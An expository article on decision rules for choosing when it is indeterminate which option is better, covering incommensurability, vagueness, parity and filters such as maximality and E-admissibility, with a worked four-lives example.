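# Decision rules for choosing when it is indeterminate which option is better

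## What it means for betterness to be indeterminate

People choosing between careers, medical treatments or public policies usually want the better option, and usually there is one. Sometimes, though, "better" is too imprecise to rank the options. There are several acceptable ways to spell out what makes one life better than another, and a life that ranks higher on one may rank lower on another. Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing in such cases. The rules differ over which options a chooser may take, and some let an earlier choice limit a later one. An AI system built to promote human welfare would also act differently depending on which rule it followed. Every such rule starts from some view of what it is for betterness to be indeterminate, and philosophers disagree about that too.

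The standard example comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) uses it as a model case. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Law is better in some respects and music in others, and neither career seems better overall.

### The small-improvement test

The two careers are not equally good, as a slight improvement to one of them shows. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) compares careers in law and philosophy, then gives the lawyer an extra $1,000. The improved legal career is plainly better than the original one. If the original were exactly as good as the philosophy career, the improved version would have to be better than the philosophy career too, because whatever is better than one of two equals is better than the other. Yet someone who was torn between the careers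 will still be torn after the raise. When two options really are equal, the person may as well toss a coin, but any small improvement to one settles the choice. If two envelopes each contain £100, for example, adding a penny to one settles which to take.

In 1986 Raz made this a general test, which Andersson and Herlitz quote in *Value Incommensurability*. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a further option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. The test also works with a slightly worse version of one option. If the two original options were equally good, this version would be worse than the other option, but often it does not seem to be. Economists knew the argument in terms of preferences before philosophers applied it to value. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

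Writers in this field use "incommensurable", "incommensurate" and "incomparable" in overlapping and sometimes conflicting senses. The label matters less than the test's result, which rules out a tie between the two careers but leaves open which relation holds between them.

### Ignorance, gaps and vagueness

One diagnosis is that the chooser does not know how the two careers compare. One is in fact better, or they are exactly equal, and the extra $1,000 may well have changed how they compare without anyone noticing. Chang replies with the example of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She is the authority on how things taste to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

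Chang admits that a defender of the ignorance view can concede the case of the drinks but not that of the careers, since nobody has that kind of authority over which career is better. Chang therefore describes a hiring committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The members have positive evidence for this verdict, and don't merely lack evidence that one philosopher has shown more talent. Anyone who insists on a hidden ranking must treat a common and careful kind of judgement as systematically mistaken. This counts against the ignorance view but doesn't refute it.

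Suppose, then, that the difficulty in comparing two options comes from betterness itself and not from gaps in the chooser's knowledge. John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), calls two things incommensurate when neither is definitely better than the other and they are not definitely equally good. He uses "definitely" where other authors use "determinately". He distinguishes two kinds of incommensurateness, hard and soft.

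Incommensurateness is hard when it is definite that neither thing is better and definite that they are not equally good. The economists' relation "Pareto-better" allows for cases like this. One state of society is Pareto-better than another when it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If a reform makes Ann richer and Ben poorer, society after the reform is definitely neither Pareto-better nor Pareto-worse than before. Raz takes the careers to be related in this way, since he thinks it is false that one is better and false that they are of equal value.

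A person's preferences can have the same structure. Preferences are incomplete when, for some pair of options, the person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Adding a small bonus to one option would make an indifferent person prefer it, but may not do so for someone whose preferences between the two are incomplete.

Incommensurateness is soft when it is vague which comparison holds. It is then neither true nor false that the legal career is better, much as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Preferences can also be indeterminate in this way, which is different from being incomplete. If a person's preferences between two options are incomplete, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent. If they are complete but indeterminate, it is true that she prefers the first, prefers the second or is indifferent, but there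 is no fact about which.

The small-improvement test does not distinguish a gap from vagueness. If it is vague whether a career in law or one in music is better, it will normally still be vague after a small raise for the lawyer. The two careers then pass the test in the sense that they are not determinately equally good, even though no comparison between them determinately fails.

Philosophers disagree about whether "better" can have real gaps, where neither of two things is at least as good as the other. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that no comparative expression in natural language has such gaps. On their view, if two things can enter into comparisons of beauty at all, one is at least as beautiful as the other, and the same holds for "good". Some of their arguments rest on the principle that something good is always better than something that is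 not. Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) replies to those arguments.

### Truth on every sharpening

Most of those who regard incommensurateness as vagueness use supervaluationism to explain how one of several things can be true of a pair of options with no fact about which one, a claim that sounds like a contradiction. Kit Fine gave the theory its classic statement in 1975. It holds that a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it fully precise. A statement containing the word is true if it is true on every sharpening and false if it is false on every sharpening. If it is true on some and false on others, it is indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false.

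Each sharpening of "bald" fixes a number of hairs below which a man counts as bald. A borderline man has fewer hairs than some of these numbers and more than others, so "he is bald" and "he is not bald" are both indeterminate. But every sharpening counts him as either bald or not bald, so "he is bald or he is not bald" is true on all of them and therefore determinately true, even though neither half is determinately true.

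"Better" works in the same way. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, imagines Katie, who is planning a holiday. She can see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, which is exciting and expensive, or lie on a beach in Florida, which is duller and cheaper. Suppose that only price and adventure matter, that the only acceptable weights for price relative to adventure are 0.5 and 0.6, and that Churchill scores higher on one of them and Florida on the other. Then "Churchill is better" is true on one sharpening and false on the other, and so is "Florida is better". "Churchill is better or Florida is better" is true on both. So it is determinately true that one of the holidays is better, but it is not determinately true of either holiday that it is the better one.

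This is odd, since an "or" statement is normally true because one of its parts is true. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, grants that it may seem puzzling but answers that the law of the excluded middle works the same way, since for any vague word F, a thing is either F or not F, even where neither half is true. This also distinguishes indeterminacy from ignorance. If Katie were merely ignorant, one of the two weights would be correct and she would have failed to find it. On supervaluationism, both weights are acceptable, and there is no further fact about which is correct for her to discover.

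The result depends on the sharpenings having no gaps, which logic does not guarantee. Broome argues that the sharpenings of a vague comparative cannot all have gaps, but he allows that some might. If none do, then for any two options it is determinately true that either one is better than the other or they are equally good.

### Why Broome prefers vagueness and Chang prefers parity

Broome once rested his case on the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He now accepts that a counterexample of Luke Elson's refutes it as a universal rule, but thinks it may hold in common cases. His main remaining argument is about gradation. Suppose the musical career stays fixed while the lawyer's income rises step by step. At some point the comparison enters a zone where neither career is determinately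 better, and as the income rises through that zone, the legal career seems to get closer to being better. Vagueness explains this, because after each step the legal career is better on all the sharpenings on which it was better before, and on some new ones. In a hard gap, every version of the legal career would stand in exactly the same relation to the musical one, definitely not better and definitely not worse. Broome also thinks vagueness gives the better account of someone who, like Sartre's student torn between his mother and the Free French, chooses twice and ends up with less than he could have had. Elson defends the same view without the collapsing principle, on grounds of economy. He argues that evaluative words are vague anyway, so if vagueness is enough to explain hard comparisons, those who posit a special kind of gap need to give a reason for it.

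Chang holds that the careers are comparable and that a fourth relation, parity, holds between them, in addition to the familiar "better", "worse" and "equally good". On Broome's definition parity is a kind of hard incommensurateness, because it is definite that neither career is better and that they are not equal. Chang's argument that such things are comparable starts from Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a small improvement to one would not change that. Talentlessi, an imaginary and dreadful sculptor, is comparable with Mozart because he is clearly less creative. A long series of sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the last in a single respect, and it is hard to believe that one such step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. The argument has the form of the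 paradox of the heap (take one grain from a heap and it is still a heap), so Chang needs a separate reason to think that hard cases like this one are not just cases of vagueness. Her reason concerns how people may settle the two kinds of case. If a man is borderline bald, one can settle the matter by stipulating that he counts as bald. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), Chang points out that stipulating that investment banking is a better career than interior design leaves the question of how they compare just as open. She adds that people can rationally change the direction of their lives in hard choices, even at some sacrifice, and that the vagueness view implies that such changes are mistakes.

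### Four lives

Well-being is a likely source of vagueness because, on many accounts, it has more than one component. Elson explains that a concept with several components can be vague because the "exchange rate" between them is vague. Baldness, for example, depends on the number of hairs, their thickness and how they are spread over the head, and nobody who learns the word learns how much thickening makes up for the loss of fifty hairs.

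Suppose that a good life is one with enjoyment and achievement in it. People who understand this concept know that both count and agree on the clear cases, but their understanding doesn't include an exact rate at which enjoyment makes up for lost achievement. Many rates fit everything they agree on, and each is an acceptable way of making "better life" precise. Giving achievement zero weight is not acceptable, because dropping one of the two components would change the concept rather than make it more precise. One can always stipulate a rate, as a philosophy department might decide that research makes up exactly a third of a candidate's merit, but Elson says such precision is often arbitrary.

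Suppose we score four lives for enjoyment and achievement, in that order. Life A is high in enjoyment and low in achievement, at (9, 3), and life B is the reverse, at (3, 9). Life B− is slightly worse than B in both respects, at (2.8, 8.6), and life M is middling in both, at (5, 5). If enjoyment has weight w and achievement has weight 1−w, the overall score of A is 9w + 3(1−w) = 3 + 6w, and the other scores are calculated in the same way. Each value of w from 0.3 to 0.7 is one sharpening.

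| Life | Enjoyment, achievement | Score on weight w | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3 | 3 + 6w | 4.8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| B | 3, 9 | 9 − 6w | 7.2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| B− | 2.8, 8.6 | 8.6 − 5.8w | 6.86 | 5.7 | 4.54 |
| M | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

B is determinately better than B− because it has more of both components, and so scores higher on any positive weights. Its lead is 0.4 − 0.2w, which falls from 0.34 to 0.26 as w increases across its range.

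A is incommensurate with B. B is better on every weight below 0.5 and A is better on every weight above it. At exactly 0.5 they tie, so it is determinate that A is better, B is better, or they are equally good, but not which. If that one weight is excluded, "A is better or B is better" is true on every remaining sharpening. The two lives need not be close in value for this to happen, since B is better by 2.4 points at one end of the range and A by 2.4 at the other.

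A is also incommensurate with B−. A and B therefore pass the small-improvement test, since B is better than B− but A is not determinately better than B−. Souring B to B− lowers the weight at which A overtakes it from 0.5 to about 0.475. A is therefore better than B− on slightly more sharpenings than it is better than B, which illustrates Broome's gradation.

A scores higher than M on every weight above one third, and M scores higher only between 0.3 and one third. That small range is enough to make A and M incommensurate, because "determinately better" requires a higher score on every sharpening, not just most. M is incommensurate with B and B− for the same kind of reason. B falls below M's score of 5 once w exceeds two thirds, and B− does so once w exceeds about 0.62.

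A trade-off between components does not always produce incommensurateness. A life at (3, 4) has more achievement than A, but its score of 4 − w is never higher than 3.7, while A never scores less than 4.8. A is determinately better because its large lead in enjoyment more than makes up for its small deficit in achievement on every acceptable weight. Elson makes the same point about the holidays. If Churchill cost only five kronor more than Florida and were far superior in every other way, nobody would hesitate to choose it.

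The example is simpler than real well-being in at least two ways. As Elson notes, exchange rates need not be constant, so a tenth unit of enjoyment might be worth less achievement than the first. The example also gives the range of acceptable weights exact ends, so 0.3 is acceptable and 0.299 is not. Broome's account of vagueness faces a similar difficulty, since it puts a sharp line between the comparisons that are true and those that are not quite true. He finds this line hard to believe in, but accepts it because hard incommensurateness, as he understands it, would require an abrupt jump from true to false.

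## Permissibility that depends on how "better" is made precise

If people ought to take the best option and it is indeterminate which option is best, then it seems to be indeterminate which option they may take. Supervaluationism gives an exact version of this idea. On any one sharpening, an option is permissible if no available option is better than it, and impermissible otherwise. An option is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every sharpening, determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none, and indeterminately permissible if it is permissible on some but not others.

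Someone who can have any of the four lives has no determinately permissible choice. A and B are each best on some weights but not on others, so both are indeterminately permissible. B− is determinately impermissible because B beats it on every weight. M is also determinately impermissible, although no single life beats it on every weight. M always scores 5, and on every weight A or B scores at least 6.

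A and B are both permissible only at a weight of 0.5, where they tie. If we exclude that weight, it is determinately true that exactly one of them is permissible, but it is indeterminate which. If "may" just means "is permissible", it is then false to tell the chooser "you may take either", although most people would give that advice.

### Rinard's rule for sets of probabilities

*A decision theory for imprecise probabilities* (Rinard 2015) applies this rule to people whose beliefs are imprecise. Some philosophers represent such a person's degrees of belief by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. If a person's confidence that it will rain is somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent, the set includes functions for every probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.8. Rinard treats each function in the set as a sharpening. An action is determinately permissible if it has the highest expected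 value, or ties for it, on every function, and determinately impermissible if it does so on none. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible.

Rinard thinks earlier writers were mistaken to assume that a decision theory must classify every action as either permissible or impermissible. If each function is a sharpening, a claim about what it is rational to do can be true on some functions and false on others, like any other vague claim.

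Rinard uses the rule to answer an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga, who offers someone two bets in quick succession. The first costs her $10 if it rains and pays $15 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if it rains and costs her $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Elga argued that rules for imprecise beliefs fail to rule out refusing both, and concluded that rational beliefs are never imprecise. Karge (2021), in *A Modified Supervaluationist Framework for Decision-Making*, explains how Rinard's rule applies to these bets. Refusing the first bet is best only if the probability of rain is above 0.6, and refusing the second is best only if it is below 0.4. Each refusal is therefore indeterminately permissible when the probabilities of rain range from 0.1 to 0.8. But no single probability function makes both refusals permissible, so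 refusing both is determinately impermissible.

Bradley (2018) points out in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that the same feature causes trouble elsewhere. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow marbles in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue", because they know the odds of the bets they prefer. The first preference makes sense only if blue is less likely than red, and the second only if blue is more likely. No probability function supports both preferences, so Rinard's rule makes the pair of choices determinately impermissible. Bradley regards this as a serious defect, because a dislike of unknown odds is one of the main reasons for representing beliefs by sets of functions.

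Karge tries to repair the rule by treating the functions as voters. An action is impermissible if more functions favour some alternative, and if the vote is tied, its permissibility is indeterminate. With 30 red marbles and 60 others, the vote is tied, so people may prefer the known odds both times. But the tie depends on the exact numbers. With only 59 others, most functions make blue less likely than red, so the bet on "not red" loses the vote. Bradley notes that people may well keep the same preferences with one marble fewer.

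This objection matters less for the four lives, where the sharpenings are ways of weighing enjoyment against achievement. The reason for having several of them does not depend on anyone's dislike of unknown odds.

### What to do with an indeterminate verdict

A person who learns that A and B are both indeterminately permissible still has to choose. In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales (2017) asks which options are choiceworthy in such cases and formulates several answers. The first, Conservative, which he finds implicit in Rinard's work, is that a determinately permissible option is choiceworthy, a determinately impermissible one is not, and there is no fact of the matter about whether an indeterminately permissible one is. The obvious reason to accept this is that "choiceworthy" might just mean "permissible", in which case one can't be indeterminate while the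 other is settled. Conservative rules out B− and M but doesn't help the person choose between A and B.

The same problem arises for moral choices. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) imagines someone who told Mary at a party that he would vote for her. His words were ambiguous and he was fairly drunk, so it is a borderline case of a promise. He has since learned that her rival Fred has much better policies. He remembers exactly what he said, so he cannot find out by further investigation whether he is bound to vote for Mary. Cases like this arise because "promise", "kill" and "person" are vague, and because there may be no exact rate at which one good makes up for the loss of another. Williams argues that people in this position need a sense of "ought" that gives them advice they can follow, which rules out "do neither" but allows "do either" when there are two options.

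If indeterminate claims are neither true nor false, one simple rule is to allow an act only when it is true that the act is permissible, and another is to allow it unless it is true that the act is impermissible. The first rule forbids voting for Mary and forbids voting for Fred, while the second allows both. Williams therefore thinks that people who hold this view of indeterminacy should prefer the second rule, but he sees a problem with it. Suppose I have promised to bring someone a blue object and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. It is not true that bringing the fork would break the promise, so the second rule allows me to bring it, even though surely I should bring the spoon.

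Liberal, a rule Bales attributes to Williams, avoids this difficulty. If any options are determinately permissible, only those are choiceworthy; otherwise, every indeterminately permissible option is choiceworthy. So I should bring the spoon, and a person choosing among the four lives may take A or B.

### Options that are best on at least one sharpening

When nothing is determinately permissible, Liberal allows exactly the E-admissible options, those that are best on at least one sharpening. Isaac Levi developed this test for people with imprecise beliefs. The test can also be used alone, without giving priority to determinately permissible options, a rule Brian Weatherson calls Caprice. Caprice would allow the greenish-blue fork, because the fork ties with the spoon on the sharpenings that count it as blue.

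Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, applies Caprice to a case adapted from Peter van Inwagen. A selfish person, Alpha, is about to enter a cabinet that will change its occupant so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. Before going in, Alpha can spend about $100 on an investment that will pay Omega thousands, or on a party. If Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 units of utility to Alpha and the party 10. If they are different people, investing is worth −100 and the party −90. Investing is best on one sharpening and the party on the other, so Caprice allows either.

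Levi adds a second step, choosing the E-admissible option whose worst result is least bad. That would mean choosing the party for Alpha, since −90 is better than −100. It would not settle the choice between A and B, because each scores 4.8 at worst. M never scores below 5, but the first step has already ruled it out.

People also can't always avoid the problem by thinking more carefully about their values. Weirich observes in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that a person's utility for an outcome may stay imprecise despite reflection if they lack the relevant experience. Someone who has never lived a life of great achievement may be in this position when choosing between A and B. Weirich allows any act that maximizes expected utility on at least one of the person's acceptable pairs of probabilities and utilities. He holds that nothing supports a stricter requirement,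 provided the description of each outcome includes the risk involved.

The main argument for Liberal is that the choices it permits are safe from criticism by anyone who stays neutral between the sharpenings. *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (Williams 2016) gives the example of choosing between an arts charity, where a gift would do 20 units of good for the arts, and a homeless charity, where it would do 25 units of good for homeless people. The acceptable weights on the arts run from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remaining weight on helping homeless people. At the lowest weight the arts charity scores 8 and the homeless charity 15, and at the highest they score 12 and 10. Anyone who blames the giver for choosing the arts must be relying on a weight below about 0.56, and those weights are no more correct than the higher ones.

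Williams calls an option with this protection weakly permissible, meaning that it is not determinately impermissible. He calls permissibility in the ordinary sense strong permissibility. This distinction explains how the friend who says "you may take either A or B" can be giving good advice. Both lives are weakly permissible, even though it may be determinately false that both are strongly permissible.

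Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* also defends the permission to take either option. Someone who walks past a row of men, each a millimetre taller than the last, and has to say whether each one is tall must change her answer from "no" to "yes" somewhere among the borderline cases. It would be unreasonable to criticize her for changing it at one borderline man and not the next. Elson adds two arguments. First, if someone takes A or B, it is indeterminate whether she has done the best thing, but if she takes anything else, she has determinately failed to. Second, if she takes A, there is no other option that she determinately ought to have taken. The second argument would also protect someone who took M, since neither A nor B is determinately the life she should have had, so only the first argument rules M out.

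### Bales's counterexample

Bales argues that Liberal allows too much. Suppose there are three options and two sharpenings. On the first sharpening, O1 is better than O2, which is better than O3. On the second, O2 and O3 are equally good and both are better than O1. No option is best on both sharpenings, so none is determinately permissible. But each is best or tied for best on one sharpening, so all three are indeterminately permissible, and Liberal allows O3. Yet there is no reason to take O3 when O2 is available, because O2 is better on one sharpening and just as good on the other. Bales argues that Conservative is also wrong here, because it implies that there is no fact about whether O3 is choiceworthy.

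He makes the example concrete by sending Alice into the cabinet. It is indeterminate whether After-Alice, the person who comes out, is Alice. If Alice chooses Wealth, After-Alice gets $20,000, and if she chooses Pittance, After-Alice gets $1. If she chooses Generous, After-Alice watches Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice hates Bob and would like him to be poor, but if she has to watch him get money, a sense of family duty makes her value it as much as money for herself. She doesn't care how much money anyone else has.

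| Choice | If After-Alice is Alice | If After-Alice is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Generous (O1) | Best | Worst |
| Wealth (O2) | Second | Tied for best |
| Pittance (O3) | Worst | Tied for best |

Liberal allows Alice to choose Pittance because, on the sharpening where After-Alice is someone else, Alice doesn't care whether that person gets $1 or $20,000. But Wealth is no worse for her on that sharpening and gets her $19,999 more on the other. The example weakens the argument from criticism, because one can object to Pittance without favouring either sharpening, just by comparing it with Wealth on both. It also gives a reason for a stricter requirement than Weirich's, which permits Pittance because Pittance maximizes utility on one acceptable way of describing what Alice wants.

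For Bales, one option indeterminacy-dominates another if it is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. His revised rule, Modest, keeps Conservative's verdicts on options that are determinately permissible or determinately impermissible. An indeterminately permissible option is choiceworthy if and only if no alternative indeterminacy-dominates it. Alice may therefore choose Wealth or Generous but not Pittance.

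Modest gives priority to determinately permissible options without a separate clause. Such an option is best on every sharpening, so it is at least as good as any indeterminately permissible alternative on all of them, and better on those where the alternative is not best. This is why the blue spoon indeterminacy-dominates the fork.

For the four lives, Modest and Liberal agree. Both allow A and B, since each is better than the other on some weights, and both reject B− and M. They disagree only if we add a fifth life, such as one at (9.3, 2.3). Its score is 2.3 + 7w, which equals A's at a weight of 0.7 and is lower than A's at every other acceptable weight. Liberal allows this life because it ties for best at 0.7, while Modest rejects it because A indeterminacy-dominates it. Both rules would reject it if the acceptable weights stopped just short of 0.7, since it would never be best, and both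 would allow it if the weights went slightly beyond 0.7, since it would beat A at the top of the range. So when the sharpenings form a continuous range, the two rules may differ only over options that tie exactly at its edge. Alice's case is more robust, because her indifference between Wealth and Pittance does not depend on the precise amounts of money.

Bales is confident that no one should choose an indeterminacy-dominated option, but less confident that Modest is the right rule. Modest rules out M, for example, which some people would find a sensible compromise between A and B. For them he suggests another rule, Cardinal Hedging, which adds up an option's value across the sharpenings.

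He also suggests a reply for defenders of Conservative. They can maintain that there is no fact about whether Pittance is choiceworthy, and that the example only reveals something about psychology. People find an indeterminately permissible option less attractive when another option indeterminacy-dominates it, but it does not follow that they ought to choose differently. The reply is consistent but hard to accept, because it implies that Alice makes no determinate mistake if she turns down $20,000 for $1, even though the larger sum could not have been worse by her own standards. It also leaves someone torn between A and B without advice.

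### Permissible preferences

Horton and Ross hold, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, that an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to some preferences that it is permissible to have. For the option to be rationally permissible, those preferences must be rationally permissible, and for it to be morally permissible, they must be morally permissible.

They propose it mainly for people who are uncertain about values, and argue that the leading views on such uncertainty demand too much, leave no room for acts that go beyond duty, and can't handle someone who gives some credence to a theory on which values are indeterminate. Permissible preferences could help make room for acts beyond duty. If morality permits a person either to care more about her own interests than about a stranger's or to care equally about both, she may be permitted either to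 keep her money or to give it away.

If each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 corresponds to a permissible preference, their view allows A and B and rejects B− and M, just as Liberal does. But it makes A and B simply permissible, because the chooser is free to prefer either. Whether it also allows Pittance depends on whether Alice may have preferences that match only the second sharpening. A defender could reply that her preferences must take account of both sharpenings.

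On all of these views, a single sharpening or preference can make an option permissible, however small its advantage. Suppose that only A and M are available. M is better only on weights below one third, and never by more than 0.2 points, while A can be better by as much as 2.2. Liberal and Modest still allow M, and so does Horton and Ross's view on the same assumption about preferences. Under Williams's rule Randomize, the chooser picks at random, with each option's chance equal to the proportion of sharpenings on which it is best. If all the weights count equally, M has a one in twelve chance of being picked over A, while A and B have equal chances against each other. These chances depend on how many sharpenings favour each option, but not on how much better one option is than the other.

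### Doubt and further deliberation

People who accept that they may take either of two options often remain uneasy about their choice. Chang takes this as further evidence that hard choices are not cases of vagueness, because someone who has to classify a borderline bald man as bald or not bald can decide arbitrarily and think no more about it.

Williams replies that the example seems different only because little is at stake. Suppose Alpha will receive some luxuries and must decide whether Omega or Beta will do forced labour to pay for them. Beta is definitely someone else, but Omega would have to work twice as hard for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, Omega should do the work, since she would be paying for her own luxuries. If not, Beta should, because the burden on Beta would be lighter. Although it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it would be callous to settle the choice by tossing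 a coin, and Alpha could reasonably keep worrying about it afterwards.

Williams's explanation is that choosing commits Alpha to a view about who Omega is, which she then has to keep to in later choices. Someone else in her position could choose the other way, and each would have to judge that the other had acted wrongly, even though both decided by the same arbitrary method. Alpha has to admit that this method often leads people to act wrongly, which gives her a reason to doubt her own decision. By contrast, someone facing a tie, such as being able to save only one of two cats from a fire, may feel terrible about the other cat without doubting that the choice was all right.

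One might object that Alpha can make her choice and still believe there is no fact about whether she is Omega, so she has no arbitrary belief to doubt. Williams answers that if her later choices have to fit the first, she will behave just like someone who believes she is Omega, or someone who believes she isn't. This answer depends on his claim that earlier choices constrain later ones, so anyone who rejects it needs another explanation of the unease.

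His account also supports Liberal's preference for determinately permissible options. If Alpha could do the work herself before entering the cabinet, she clearly should, rather than leave it to Omega. It would then be determinate that the person who enjoys the luxuries is the one who did the work for them, and she would have nothing to doubt.

Elson is more concerned with why people keep deliberating before they choose. Chang thinks this can be rational even when existing reasons have run out, because people can create new reasons by an act of will. Elson thinks the benefits and drawbacks of deliberation are enough to explain when it is rational. It can be worth continuing even when one option already seems best. He once kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding what looked like the best one, partly to reassure himself that he wasn't making an expensive mistake. Deliberation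 can also be a waste of time even when two options are incommensurate, as when one bunch of bananas is bigger and another is in slightly better condition.

He accepts that incommensurateness and continued deliberation are connected to some extent. It is often unclear whether two options are incommensurate, and it may be indeterminate whether more thought is worth the time it takes. People also find indeterminacy puzzling. Most people asked to pick out the shortest tall man in a room would hesitate for a while, even though the man they finally chose would be no better an answer than the borderline man they first thought of. These facts explain why people hesitate, but they don't show that hesitating leads to better choices.

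Thinking further about what makes a life good may settle which option is better, depending on how close the options are to being determinately ranked. M is a permissible alternative to A only because some weights below one third are acceptable. If someone decided that those weights give too little importance to enjoyment, A would become determinately better than M. To reach a similar result about A and B, she would have to rule out every weight on one side of 0.5.

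## Dominance and maximality

Liberal and Modest first identify the best option on each sharpening. Other rules compare the options with one another and reject an option only if a rival is better on every sharpening. The simplest and strictest way to use such comparisons is to choose an option only if it beats every rival on every sharpening. This rule usually selects no option. None of the four lives qualifies, since none is best on every weight.

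The philosopher Henry Kyburg discussed an even stricter rule, which he called Principle III. It allows an option only if its lowest score is at least as high as the highest score of every rival. When B and B− are the only lives available, the rule gives no guidance, even though B is better on every weight, because B can score as low as 4.8 and B− as high as 6.86.

Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, argues that a rule that so often selects nothing should become a filter, which removes options that clearly lose a comparison instead of requiring an option to win every one. Bradley draws on the economist Amartya Sen to distinguish an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other available option, from a maximal one, which no available option is better than. When "better" ranks every pair of options consistently, the optimal and maximal options are the same. When it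 leaves some pairs unranked, there may be no optimal option, but a finite set of options always contains a maximal one.

### Three filters

Let v(x, w) be the score of option x on weight w. The three filters in the table remove an option under different conditions.

| Filter | Keeps option x if | Lives it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | for every rival y, max v(x, w) ≥ min v(y, w), taking the maximum and minimum over all weights | A, B, B−, M |
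| Maximality | for every rival y, there is a weight w with v(x, w) ≥ v(y, w) | A, B, M |
| E-admissibility | there is a weight w such that, for every rival y, v(x, w) ≥ v(y, w) | A, B |

Interval dominance removes an option only if its highest score is below some rival's lowest score. Among the four lives, M has the highest minimum score, 5. Every life scores at least 5 on some weight, so all four stay, even B−, although B is determinately better. Interval dominance would remove the life at (3, 4), which never scores more than 3.7.

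Maximality removes an option if any one rival is determinately better than it. This rule removes B− but not M, since neither A nor B is better than M on every weight. E-admissibility also removes M, because M is not best on any weight.

Most writing on these filters is about sets of probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same for weights. With weight w, the score of a life at (9, 3) equals the expected value of a gamble that pays 9 with probability w and 3 otherwise. A similar idea appears in work on choosing by several criteria. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes methods that count one option as "necessarily preferred" to another when every model that fits what is known about a person's preferences gives that ranking.

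*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2007) cites the statistician Peter Walley for maximality, and both I. J. Good and Levi for E-admissibility. An online discussion post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, tentatively traces maximality further back, to Sen (1970).

### Why each filter is stricter than the one before

Every E-admissible option is maximal. If x is E-admissible, it is best, or ties for best, on some weight. No rival scores higher than x on that weight, so no rival scores higher than x on every weight, and x is maximal.

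Every maximal option also survives interval dominance. If interval dominance removes x, some rival's lowest score is above x's highest. That rival scores higher than x on every weight, so x is not maximal.

The first proof works if "beats" means "scores higher on every sharpening". Bradley uses a weaker test, Bales's indeterminacy-dominance, on which a rival can beat an option even if the two tie on some sharpenings. On that test, an E-admissible option may fail to be maximal, as Alice's choice of Pittance does. The proof still works for any option that is the sole best on some sharpening, because no rival is as good on that sharpening.

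Troffaes gives an example of six bets on a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. Interval dominance keeps five of the bets, maximality four and E-admissibility three. The bet that maximality keeps and E-admissibility removes pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Like M, it is never best, but no single rival is better at every probability in that range.

Interval dominance can still be useful as a first step. With n options, it needs 2n calculations of a highest or lowest expected value, while maximality needs n² − n. For 100 options, that is 200 calculations versus 9,900. Interval dominance never removes an option that the other two rules would keep, so Troffaes suggests applying it first and then using a stricter rule on the remaining options.

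### The option in the middle

M survives maximality because A is not better than M when enjoyment has a low weight, and B is not better than M when it has a high one. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, compare this to advice from a committee of experts. An option is E-admissible if at least one expert thinks it is the best of all. It is maximal if, for each rival, at least one expert does not prefer the rival, and this can be a different expert each time. An expert who gives enjoyment a weight of 0.3 would defend M against A but choose B, and one who gives it 0.7 would defend M against B but choose A.

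Bales gives the simplest form of the problem, with two sharpenings and three options. On the first sharpening, O4 is better than O5, which is better than O6, and on the second the order is reversed. The question is whether it is ever all right to choose O5.

On one argument, O5 is not choiceworthy because it is not best on either sharpening and is therefore determinately impermissible. This follows if "choiceworthy" and "permissible" are linked by their meanings. The link may leave open what to do about indeterminately permissible options, but O5 isn't one of them.

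The argument for allowing O5 is that it never comes last on any sharpening, while O4 and O6 each come last on one. People often hedge like this when they are uncertain. If someone knows that one of two options is excellent and the other terrible, but can't tell which is which, it can be sensible to take a third option that she knows is not the best. If indeterminacy is like uncertainty, taking O5 can be sensible for the same reason.

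That comparison is open to doubt. Someone who is uncertain hedges against a fact she doesn't know. If it is indeterminate whether A or B is the better life, there is no such fact, so it is less clear what choosing M would protect her from. A hedger can answer that she wants to avoid doing badly by any acceptable standard, whether or not one of those standards is correct. That aim is coherent, but M does little to achieve it, because its worst score is only 0.2 points above the worst score of A or B.

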